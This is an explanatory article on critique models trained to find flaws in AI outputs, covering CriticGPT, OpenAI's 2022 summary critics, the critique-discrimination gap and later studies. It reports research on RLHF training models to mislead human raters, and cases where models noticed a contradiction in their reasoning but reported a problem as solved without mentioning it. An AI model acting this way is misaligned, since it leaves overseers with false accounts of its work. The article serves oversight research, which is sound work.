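# Critique models trained to find flaws in AI outputs

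## What a critique model is and why one is trained

A critique model, or critic, is a language model trained to read a question and an answer and write down what is wrong with the answer. The answer usually comes from another language model, called the generator. Developers train critics because people now have to judge a lot of machine-written work, such as programs, summaries and mathematical proofs, in which mistakes are hard to see. OpenAI presented critics for summaries in 2022 and for code in 2024, and other companies and university groups have built more since.

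The code critic, CriticGPT, is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained mostly on programs in which contractors had deliberately inserted bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function expanded the path to its full form and used `startswith()` to check that it began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT commented that this check was insecure: "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly."

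Both points are right. A file at `/safedir_private/passwords.txt` lies outside the safe directory, but its path begins with the same eight characters, so the function opens it. A symlink, a file that redirects to another location, can point anywhere even if it is inside `/safedir`. The comment also recommended `os.path.commonpath()`, which compares paths folder by folder. This fixes the first problem but not the second, because `commonpath()` doesn't follow symlinks either. So even a critique chosen as a showcase is better at identifying the flaw than at fixing it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) print the rest of the critique, which also objects that the function opens files only for reading and that its error messages might leak details. They concede that these other comments overstate the severity of the problems.

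A reward model, which scores outputs so that training can favour the high-scoring ones, would have given ChatGPT's function a single number. A model acting as a judge would have given a verdict, such as "incorrect" or "worse than another answer". Even if the score or verdict was accurate, a reader would still have to go through the function to learn why. A critique gives the reader something to test. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", which is whatever a checker needs to evaluate the claim, such as a counterexample or a failing test. Here the witness would be a folder called `/safedir_private`.

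The format comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), in which a model receives a question and an answer and writes a critique of the answer. The researchers trained the same models on related tasks: judging whether an answer has flaws, judging whether a critique is valid and helpful, and writing a refinement, a new answer that responds to a critique. A model can be good at judging whether an answer has flaws but bad at naming them, a difference known as the critique-discrimination gap.

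### What critics are supposed to repair

The original reason for training critics comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made ChatGPT possible. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model rates them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Developers can reward correctness directly when a program can check the result, as with arithmetic or code that has unit tests. For other tasks, the quality of the training signal is limited by how well people judge the answers.

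*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates what developers want (a correct answer), what they can measure (a rating from a person with limited time) and what they train on (a reward model's imitation of such ratings). If people tend to approve confident answers with neat quotations, the reward model learns the same bias. Training can then raise the score either by making answers correct or by making them look correct. In the second case, the ratings go up and nobody notices a problem.

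It is less clear how often this happens. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge answers about long reading passages, and found that RLHF raised the rate at which they approved wrong answers by 24 percentage points. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found serious faults in the set-up. The training code had cut the passages so short that in roughly 86 to 88 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer, and the reward model was never given the passage. They fixed these faults, switched to a newer model and re-ran only one setting, where training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The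 faults make the 24-point rise poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, though the reasoning behind the experiment still holds.

OpenAI's argument for CriticGPT is that as ChatGPT improves, its remaining mistakes get subtler, and the people who compare its answers miss more of them. The argument doesn't depend on the model misleading people. A rater who misses the `startswith()` vulnerability will prefer the insecure function if it is tidier than a secure one, and training on that preference will teach the model to write tidy but insecure functions.

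### Checking a flaw and finding one

Critics are trained in the hope that people can confirm flaws they could not have found themselves. A reviewer can confirm CriticGPT's comment on ChatGPT's function by creating a folder with a similar name and running the function once, whereas declaring the function safe would require ruling out every way of abusing it.

Saunders and colleagues explain the idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to solve. A person who grades answers unaided can supervise tasks whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find (the class NP). A person who grades critiques can in principle supervise tasks one level higher, where an answer is good if no valid critique of it exists. The critic searches for flaws, and the person judges one critique at a time. The analogy assumes a critic with unlimited ability to search,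 which no real model has.

Some direct evidence supports the hope. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had one language model, gpt-oss-120b, judge attempted proofs of research-level mathematics in two ways. When it judged a whole proof at once, it scored 0.68 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is guessing). When it judged whether a particular proposed error was real and serious, it scored 0.90. The two scores come from different sets of cases, and the second assumes that someone has already proposed the error. A better test is the full system, in which one stage searches the proof for possible errors and another checks each of them. With at most 5 percent of valid proofs wrongly rejected, that system rejected 58 percent of the invalid ones. Repeated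 votes by the same model on the whole proof rejected 36 percent, and the gain from adding votes levelled off.

The evidence from people is weaker than it first looks, because much of the measured gain came from having extra opinions. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 32 graduates answered exam questions. On school mathematics, people answering from scratch were right 66 percent of the time. Those who first read and compared two other people's answers reached 83 percent, and those who also read two such comparisons reached 91. But each later group had seen more of other people's work. When several people's votes were pooled at each level to equalize the total effort, the advantage shrank but did not disappear, with scores of 82, 87 and 91 percent on mathematics and 84, 85 and 86 percent on civil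 service questions.

Sometimes checking a critique is no easier than finding the flaws without one. McAleese and colleagues print another CriticGPT review, of a short encryption program. One comment warns that the program imports its library under a name that could clash with an outdated package. Another warns that the program discards the authentication tag, which shows whether anyone has altered the message. According to the caption, at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but it doesn't identify which. To find out, a reader must know how two Python packages are named and what the tag is for, which is roughly the knowledge needed to review the program without help. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* makes the more general point that detecting some false claims takes as much expertise as producing the correct answer. Saunders and colleagues add that a misleading critique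 of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one. Errors can also be spread over many parts of an answer, which OpenAI lists as a problem that CriticGPT does not address.

A critic can also fail by finding nothing worth checking. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors pairs of solutions to hard competition programming problems, one of which passed the tests and one of which failed, and asked them to pick the passing one within 20 minutes without running any code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspected this was because they had sampled many solutions to get pairs that hard, but only one critique for each. A confirmed flaw shows that an answer is bad, but a critic may find no flaws only because it isn't good enough to spot them.

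### False alarms, nitpicks and missed errors

Suppose a generator writes a Python function to average a list of whole numbers, but the function crashes on an empty list and leaves out the last number. A critic returns four comments. One correctly reports the crash. The other three falsely claim that large integers will overflow, that the function alters the caller's list, and that it rounds the result.

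Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, here one in four, or 25 percent. Recall is the share of real problems that the critic reports, here one in two, or 50 percent. The three untrue comments are false alarms. If the comment about rounding had instead objected to an uninformative variable name, it would have been a nitpick, a real problem too small to matter. Precision would then be 50 percent if nitpicks count and 25 percent if they don't, so a precision figure means little unless readers know whether it includes them. Nie and colleagues have their checker label each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial.

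A critic can nearly always raise its recall by writing more comments. Each extra comment might catch a flaw the others missed, but it might also be a false alarm, and someone has to read it either way. The right balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms depends on who reads the comments.

### Who uses a critique

The `startswith()` comment gives a human labeler a reason to lower a rating. The labeler can test the comment and discard it if it is wrong, but testing takes a few minutes, and the labeler may believe a false alarm that sounds expert.

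A generator uses the same comment to revise its answer, so the comment needs to be actionable as well as true. The incomplete advice about `commonpath()` would do more harm here than with a labeler who only wants to know whether the function is safe. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of written feedback for language models, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones. They also give a reason to train a separate critic. Developers commonly ask the generator to criticise itself, but self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots, and dedicated critics do better in the studies they cover.

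Developers can also turn the critique into a reward for training the generator. The simplest rule would give 0 if the critic reports a serious flaw and 1 if it doesn't. Unlike a revision, which fixes one answer, a reward changes how the generator answers from then on. But the reward is only a number, so it leaves out the explanation about folder names and symlinks. False alarms are also more dangerous here because nobody has to read the individual comments. If the critic regularly objects to a harmless habit, the generator will learn to avoid it.

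Critics themselves often learn from rewards, and a common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, each output gets a reward, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage of an output = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Nie and colleagues train their error checker this way, with eight attempts for each case. If two of the eight earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25, and the two successes get an advantage of about 1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that case. *RePO* (2025) traces this limitation to prompts that are too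 easy or too hard. *FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO also gives every step of an output the same credit. A critique with one correct comment and three false alarms therefore becomes more or less likely as a whole, unless the designers of the reward find a way around this.

The word "critic" can be confusing in the literature on GRPO, where it has a different meaning. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), for instance, says that GRPO extends an older algorithm, PPO, and "omits the critic model". That critic is a network that estimates how much reward to expect, and it does not write critiques.

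## How OpenAI's 2022 critics helped people find flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained OpenAI's first critics by imitation, without any rewards. Paid labelers wrote critiques of short summaries, and a language model learned to predict these critiques. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) presented the work as a proof of concept, because people can check a summary well without help. Labelers who saw the model's critiques still found about 50 percent more flaws than labelers who didn't.

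### The summaries and the training data

Each task starts with a passage from a short story, Wikipedia article or web page, and a question about one aspect of it. The model answers with a summary of at most a paragraph. Labelers wrote over 6,000 questions, with summaries, for over 2,000 passages. They chose questions that a keyword search couldn't answer, and usually included one about a topic the passage doesn't cover, for which the correct summary is blank.

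One passage is a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. When asked about the setting, the model wrote that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The table uses this story to illustrate the six tasks the model learned.

| Task | What the model receives | What it writes | In the example | Training examples from labelers |
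|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Question | A summary | A medieval kingdom | 6,235 |
| Critiqueability | Question, summary | Whether the summary has flaws | Yes | 31,279 |
| Critique | Question, summary | A flaw | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." | 15,277 |
| Helpfulness | Question, summary, critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful | Yes | 41,724 |
| Conditional refinement | Question, summary, critique | A new summary that addresses the critique | Adds "in the video game Minecraft" | 14,323, shared with direct refinement |
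| Direct refinement | Question, summary | A better summary, with no critique to go on | Adds that the setting is in a video game | Half of the refinements, with the critique removed |

Most of these tasks require a model's output, so the researchers collected the data in rounds and trained a new model after each one. Labelers first wrote questions and summaries. In the second round, they saw several summaries by the new model, rated each from 1 to 7, listed its flaws in rough order of severity, and often rewrote it to fix one flaw after another. A summary counted as flawless if the labeler listed no flaws, so critiqueability needed no separate labeling. In the third round, the model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and labelers judged which ones were helpful.

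The researchers turned the two yes-or-no tasks into scores by looking at how much probability the model gave to each word:

score = probability of "Yes" ÷ (probability of "Yes" + probability of "No")

OpenAI's researchers needed the helpfulness score because the critic had to write a critique even if the summary was perfect. The score gave some idea of whether the critique was worth reading.

Saunders and colleagues used one model for all six tasks so that the critic would be exactly as capable as the generator. They hoped the critic would then recognise any mistake the generator could recognise. But they acknowledge that a model trained to imitate labelers is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written.

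### The assistance experiment

In the main experiment, labelers had to list as many different flaws in a summary as they could. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which was longer than those used in training, because the researchers expected help to matter more with long texts. Each question came with three summaries. The best model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a planted flaw meant to be serious but hard to spot.

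Half of the labelers worked alone and half had help. With three summaries to review, this made six conditions. Six labelers took one condition each, with no time limit, and none had seen the passage before. The help was eight critiques from the best model, which had also written the first summary. The researchers varied the sampling randomness to get different critiques, removed duplicates, and sorted the rest by helpfulness score. Labelers could click a button to adopt a critique and then edit it.

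Labelers edited only 15.3 percent of the critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted labelers wrote in total. Since assistance raised the total by only half, assisted labelers must have written about half as many critiques of their own as unassisted labelers did. So some of the suggestions probably pointed out flaws that people would have found anyway.

The suggestions didn't noticeably change how long the work took. In an earlier trial, labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary without suggestions, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and spent about six minutes in each case. Highlighting quotations that supported each critique saved a little under a minute but didn't help people find more flaws. Simply highlighting wording that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

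Most of the additional flaws that labelers found with the critiques' help were minor, and most were omissions. Labelers also found more major and critical flaws, and modestly more factual errors. They found at least one flaw in 78 percent of model-written summaries with help and 54 percent without. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with help.

A lower rating is only an improvement if the summary deserved it. In one published sample, the model summarised the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. The labeler without help found nothing wrong and gave the summary 7. The labeler with help adopted a suggestion that it should say the Treasury is the government's finance department, and gave it 5. That is a nitpick at best, since the question was about the Treasury's responsibilities, and the model's own helpfulness score for the critique was just 0.17. Every summary leaves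 something out, so a critic can always find an omission to criticise.

### Why some summaries were misleading on purpose

The extra critiques might therefore mean that the critic helped people notice real flaws, or that it persuaded them to accept complaints they should have rejected. Neither the number of critiques nor the ratings can show which happened.

The labelers who wrote the misleading summaries knew what was wrong with them, so these summaries can be used to test whether the model's critiques helped people find real flaws or only made them readier to complain. Each writer recorded the planted flaw, checked whether other labelers had found it, and judged whether those labelers' other critiques were valid. If people had only become readier to complain, the share of valid critiques should have fallen, and people would have had little reason to find the planted flaw much more often.

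Labelers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half standard errors. This is good evidence that the help worked, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Precision, the share of critiques that the authors considered valid, hardly changed, at 71 percent with help and 73 percent without.

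In one sample, an honest summary said that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs works to prevent offences by the police service and its own staff. A labeler wrote a misleading version by changing "the police service" to "judges". A labeler checking this version without help complained about two omissions but missed the change. The critic pointed out that the ministry isn't responsible for offences by judges, and a labeler who saw this critique adopted it.

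The critic did not always help. The misleading summary about the Isle of Man Treasury left out a sentence saying that there were almost 50 responsibilities. Neither labeler noticed the omission, and the one who had the critic's help adopted a different critique, which had a helpfulness score of 0.04.

The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Combined with the percentages above, this implies that the number of critiques the authors rejected also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, even though precision was stable. The increase in false alarms matters most if the critiques lower ratings that are then used for training.

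A former colleague of the team discussed the results on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, in a post that shares the announcement's title, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The colleague called the misleading summaries the cleanest evaluation in the paper and predicted that the result would also hold for a model's natural errors, which are much harder to measure. The prediction is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because labelers designed these flaws to fool other people, and a model's own mistakes may be harder or easier for a critic of the same ability to see.

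Finding flaws also differs from the task RLHF usually requires, which is choosing the better of two answers. The researchers tried that task first, treating the combined judgement of five unassisted people as correct. Human-written critiques made a single labeler significantly more accurate, while model-written critiques gave a small improvement that could have been noise. The comparisons did get faster, but the researchers dropped this design because it needed too much labeling to show an effect. The flaw-finding experiment therefore shows that critiques help people list flaws, but it is weaker evidence that they would improve the preference data used in RLHF. Later experiments have tested more directly whether critiques make people's judgements more accurate or just more dependent on the AI.

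### Larger models and subtler flaws

Critics have to keep up with generators to help supervise better models. It wasn't obvious that they would, because a larger model should be better at spotting flaws but should also write summaries with fewer and subtler flaws.

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing ability, each criticising its own summaries. The abler models' summaries were harder to criticise. The share in which labelers found no flaw rose from under 15 percent for the weakest models to over 30 percent for the best. Even so, labelers more often rated the larger models' critiques of their own summaries as helpful. This was true even when the count included summaries in which the labelers had found no flaw.

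The researchers didn't claim that the trend always holds. Their training data contained more critiques of summaries by larger models, although they thought this made little difference. They also tested the models on four artificial tasks where a program could check the critiques: adding six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order, solving logic puzzles and answering multiple-choice reading questions. The trend on these tasks was similar but less consistent. The researchers didn't know whether it would hold if both the generator and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning, which is how developers have trained many later critics.

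Labelers found critiques from the best of these critics helpful substantially less often than critiques written by humans. They still found them helpful more often than critiques from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions but not specifically to criticise. Two years later, however, McAleese and colleagues found that for code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases.

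### Rewriting a summary after a critique

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model could use its own critiques to write better summaries. They compared conditional refinement, in which the model revises a summary after seeing a critique, with direct refinement, in which it revises the summary without one. They included direct refinement because a model might improve a summary merely by having a second try. In both cases the model kept the original if its critiqueability score suggested that the new version was no better.

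Revising a summary in response to a single critique (conditional refinement) had no clear advantage over revising it without one (direct refinement). Conditional refinement did better when the model wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. But direct refinement can benefit from extra attempts too. When the model wrote eight direct refinements and picked the one it rated least open to criticism, the result was at least as good and possibly better. Writing eight summaries from scratch and picking the best was also competitive. The researchers concluded that using critiques may not be better than spending the same amount of computation on these other methods.

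The Minecraft story suggests why direct refinement is such a strong alternative to refinement with critiques. When the model rewrote its summary without any critique, it added that the setting was a video game, the same change recommended in the critique. A model that can find a flaw while writing a critique can sometimes also find it while rewriting.

These results apply only to the larger models. Small models gained almost nothing from either kind of refinement, and when the researchers forced small models to accept their own rewrites, the critique-based ones were exceptionally bad. For the large models, the Alignment Forum post reports that rewrites had a win rate of about 60 percent against the originals, and describes this as suggestive but too small to be decisive.

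Refinements could also introduce new errors. In one summary, the local Black Lives Matter chapter accused Washington's mayor of appeasing white liberals while ignoring its demands. The critique was correct that the summary omitted President Trump's views. The refinement added some of them but attributed the chapter's accusation to Trump as well. The labeler still ranked the refinement above the original.

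The more recent *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the generator, the critic and the rewriting model. On all five tasks, rewriting with a critique from even the smallest critic beat rewriting without one. For summaries of news articles, the gain was about 5 percentage points in the share of key facts covered. Making the critic larger added little, but the rewriting model mattered a great deal. In 12 of 30 set-ups, the final answer was worse than the first draft. In 41 of 50 bad rewrites examined, the weak rewriting model had damaged parts of the answer that were already correct, even though the critique was not misleading.

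This comparison doesn't show whether a critique is worth the additional model call it requires. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared two methods that generated the same number of tokens. On two sets of mathematics problems, small models either criticised and rewrote their answers three times, or answered repeatedly and took the most common answer. Repeated answering scored higher at every model size. For the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters, it scored 3.6 points higher on the easier problems and 6.3 higher on the harder ones. Much larger models might do better at rewriting. Taking the most common answer also requires answers that match, and no two summaries are likely to be identical, so the closest equivalent for summaries is to write eight and pick the best. *RealCritic* (2025) reported mixed results for self-criticism. Compared with answering directly, it changed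 models' average scores by between −5.1 and +3.3 percent, with the largest gain in OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini.

None of this is a strong argument against using critiques to help people. More sampling can produce a better summary, but it doesn't show a labeler what is wrong with the summary they are evaluating.

### An easy task without firm answers

The most obvious weakness of the 2022 experiments is that the task was easy. People needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and they could always read the passage. Critics had little room to help, so the results may understate what they can do. But critics are most needed for work that people can't check well by themselves, and their help might fail there. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan for solving climate change, where a critique might depend on an economic forecast that is as hard to judge as the plan.

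The critic had also learned from the same group of labelers it later helped. The researchers describe this as using the model to make the labelers more careful. That is useful, but less of an achievement than finding flaws that careful people would miss.

There was also no firm standard for what counts as a flaw. When two labelers compared critiques, they agreed about which was more helpful around 75 percent of the time, no better than their agreement about summaries. This is some evidence against the idea that critiques are easier to judge than the answers they criticise. Part of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, since readers differ over which omitted details are important, and in that case no summary could satisfy everyone.

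The researchers released their data, and others have since used it to train critics. *RL4F* (2023), for example, used 14,230 training examples from it to train a critic with reinforcement learning. Better training may not remove another limit, the critique-discrimination gap, which was no smaller in the larger 2022 models.

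## Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues measured the critique-discrimination gap in their summarization models by comparing three abilities: writing answers, telling good answers from bad ones, and writing critiques that help a person see the difference.

### Putting three abilities on one scale

An answer, a yes-or-no judgement and a critique are hard to compare directly. The researchers converted each ability into the quality of the answers it leads to:

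- **G (generator)** is the average quality of one answer.
- **D (discriminator)** is the average quality when the model writes two answers to the same question and picks the one it considers less likely to have flaws.
- **C (critique)** is the average quality when the model writes a critique of each of the two answers and a person judges whether the critiques are valid and how severe the flaws are. The answer with the less severe valid criticism wins.

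The critique-discrimination gap, or CD gap, is D minus C.

Suppose a generator gets 40 percent of questions right, and its two attempts at a question are independent. Both answers are right 16 percent of the time, both are wrong 36 percent of the time, and exactly one is right in the remaining 48 percent. The choice only matters in that last group. If the discriminator picks the right answer in 80 percent of those cases, and the critiques lead to the right answer in 70 percent, then:

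D = 16% + 0.8 × 48% = 54.4%

C = 16% + 0.7 × 48% = 49.6%

CD gap = 54.4% − 49.6% = 4.8 percentage points

Tossing a coin would give 16 + 24 = 40 percent, the same as G, and a perfect choice would give 64 percent.

More generally, let p be the probability that the generator is right. When exactly one of two answers is right, let d and c be the probabilities of picking it with the discriminator and with the critiques. The gap is then 2p(1 − p)(d − c), so it depends on the generator as well as the critic. If this generator improved to 90 percent and nothing else changed, the gap would shrink to 1.8 points, although the critic would be no better at explaining flaws. Comparing the size of the gap between tasks or models is therefore risky.

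This design compares two answers to the same question, so a discriminator can't score well just by recognising which questions are hard. It could do so if we counted correct verdicts on a mixed set of answers, because answers to hard questions are more often wrong.

Summaries are rarely just right or wrong, so labelers rated them from 1 to 7, marked whether they were flawless, and compared them with other summaries by the same model. An ordinary summary wins 50 percent of these comparisons by definition, and always choosing the better of two summaries would raise the win rate to 75 percent.

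### The results from 2022

The direction of the gap depended on the task. For the four artificial tasks, a program took the place of the human judge.

| Task | What a valid critique has to name | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A flaw in the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT: choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds | A clause that doesn't hold | Positive |
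| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |
| RACE: multiple-choice reading questions | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. On most of the artificial tasks it may have shrunk as models got larger, but on RACE it grew. The researchers were unsure whether anyone could close the gap in general, and they expected this to be harder on realistic tasks.

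A negative gap implies that a model can point out flaws better than it can detect them, which seems odd. The likely cause is that a program judges the critiques. If the critic wrongly claims that a digit in a sum should be 4, the program rejects the claim and the answer isn't penalised. The critic can therefore guess without much risk, but nothing corrects the discriminator's guesses. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would disappear if the model had to assess its own critiques, but they didn't investigate this.

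People gave the summary critic the same kind of help, and it still did worse than the discriminator. Showing people eight critiques of each summary instead of one raised C, though apparently not to the level of D. In one published sample, the model summarised the tension in a short story and estimated a 0.88 probability that its summary had a flaw. A labeler found only two of the model's eight critiques helpful. One of the rejected critiques was "The answer misrepresents the text", which may well be true but doesn't show the labeler where to look.

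The researchers also had their largest model, instead of a human judge, choose between honest summaries and deliberately misleading ones. The model chose better when it used its own verdict on each summary than when it used the helpfulness score of its best critique, however many critiques it wrote. This comparison put the critiques at a slight disadvantage, because the helpfulness score doesn't distinguish a nitpick from a serious error.

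### What the discriminator may be responding to

Saunders and colleagues took the gap on summaries to mean that even large models have relevant knowledge they don't put into critiques. But a discriminator can be right without having found a flaw. The researchers themselves suggest it might recognise a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler's summaries tend to be worse. In that case the model hasn't identified a flaw that the critic could explain, and the gap overstates how much the model leaves out.

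A more recent experiment shows that a model can correctly judge a solution to be flawed on the basis of something other than the flaw itself. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models read step-by-step solutions and had to flag the first wrong step. When they were also given the correct final answer, they missed only 17 percent of the flawed solutions, down from 38 percent. But the share of solutions in which they flagged a step after the real error rose from 21 to 35 percent. The share in which they named the right step, calculated by subtraction, rose from about 26 to 38 percent. The correct answer therefore helped models both detect flawed solutions and locate the error, but much of the improvement in detection came without an accurate account of what went wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) draws a related distinction between where an error becomes visible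 and where it entered the argument.

Some researchers instead look in the model's internal activations for signs of error that don't appear in its output. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, to predict whether an answer is wrong. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics problems in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's stated confidence was nearly as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87). They concluded that models detect their own errors internally but still express confidence in the wrong answers.

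Their other results make this less convincing. When they used the probe to choose among three solutions to the same problem, it picked a correct one 58 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a random choice. With twelve solutions, the probe was right 62 percent of the time, random choice 56 percent, and taking the most common answer 75 percent. The probe showed no clear benefit with a 7-billion-parameter model either. A probe that had found the mistakes should have done much better. Much of its success probably came from recognising hard problems, which the 2022 design rules out. That can't be the whole explanation, because wrong solutions got somewhat higher error scores than correct solutions to the same problem.

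Even when a probe finds an error, the model may not be able to use the information the probe detected. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly in five small models, but were close to chance at predicting which errors would spoil the final answer. A probe is trained separately from the model, so its success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model could turn it into a critique.

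### Verdicts and explanations in newer models

There appear to be no published measurements of the CD gap, as defined in 2022, for models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer results sound similar but measure something else. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) reports a "self-critique gap", which compares how well a model judges its own reasoning with how well it judges other models' reasoning. *CriticBench* (2024) tested 17 models and found that inconsistencies between their abilities to answer, criticise and correct shrank as models got larger. This doesn't establish that the CD gap closes with scale, because CriticBench counts a critique as good whenever its verdict is correct, as *RealCritic* points out. That scoring can't show whether the explanations have caught up with the verdicts.

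The closest later evidence comes from computer security. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 114 functions with known vulnerabilities and the repaired version of each. The models had to say whether the code was vulnerable and name the root cause. GPT-5 compared the stated cause with a diagnosis that human experts had checked. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725, or 30 percent, came with the wrong cause. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless line, and described the line that caused the problem as "good practice". A developer who trusted this explanation would repair the wrong line and leave the vulnerability in place.

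The 30 percent is not a reliable measure of how often models detect flaws they can't explain, because many of the correct verdicts must have been lucky guesses. Only 52.5 percent of the models' 4,560 verdicts were correct, on a test where guessing would get half of them right. Even Grok-4, one of the stronger models, was right in only 128 of 228 cases when it had no hint about the type of vulnerability. A model that guesses correctly has no knowledge of the flaw to explain. The result is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because the verdict is right, but it is weak evidence of a CD gap.

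Other results suggest that models which detect flaws reliably also explain them well. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), human evaluators gave Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations full marks 94 percent of the time. The models that were worse at detecting vulnerabilities also made more mistakes explaining them.

*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) includes a small critique task in which 13 models checked worked solutions to mechanics problems. Each flawed solution had one planted error. Together, the models detected the error in 261 of 273 cases and located the first wrong step in 259. They raised false alarms on two of the 273 correct solutions. Detection and location rates were almost the same, but most models scored close to the maximum, so harder problems might reveal a difference. A model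 can also locate a wrong step without explaining what is wrong with it, or explain the error correctly and still give bad advice. *Critique-RL* (2025) shows a partly trained critic that detects an error but makes a suggestion that leads to another wrong answer, which is one reason to reward verdicts and advice separately.

### Failing to look and failing to report

A model may fail to mention a flaw because it can't explain it, because it never checked for it, or because it found the flaw but left it out of the final answer. The CD gap covers only the first case. The other two need different remedies and account for some of the most striking recent results.

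In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (May 2025), Li, Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,200 mathematics problems into which they had introduced errors, such as contradictory conditions or a faulty step in a partial solution. They posed each problem once as an ordinary question and once with an instruction to check for errors. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out the error in 4 percent of cases without the instruction and 74 percent with it. GPT-4o went from 11 to 57 percent, and DeepSeek-V3, which did best without the instruction, went from 41 to 69 percent.

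These models could clearly explain many flaws that they didn't mention unprompted. The percentages alone don't show whether they had failed to look for the flaws or failed to report them. In one case, DeepSeek-R1's recorded reasoning shows a failure to report. The problem said that Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, but also that she used 182 yards, which is half a skein. The model went over the conflict repeatedly in its reasoning and decided to ignore the quarter. Its final answer gave a total of 364 yards and didn't mention the contradiction. Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour in o3-mini and o4-mini, but they give only individual cases and don't count how often it happens.

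Yang and Wang made that count for newer models. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version that was physically impossible because of one changed detail. Models had to end their reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and received no warning that a problem might be flawed. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads should lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem says that a gauge shows the end 2.84 mm lower than before. The replies to this problem show how differently models can fail:

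- GPT-6-Astra reported that it could not solve the problem and explained the contradiction.
- Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out that the gauge reading was inconsistent, ignored it, and reported the problem as solved.
- Claude Sonnet 5 considered the reading but took it as proof that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading in its calculation without questioning it.

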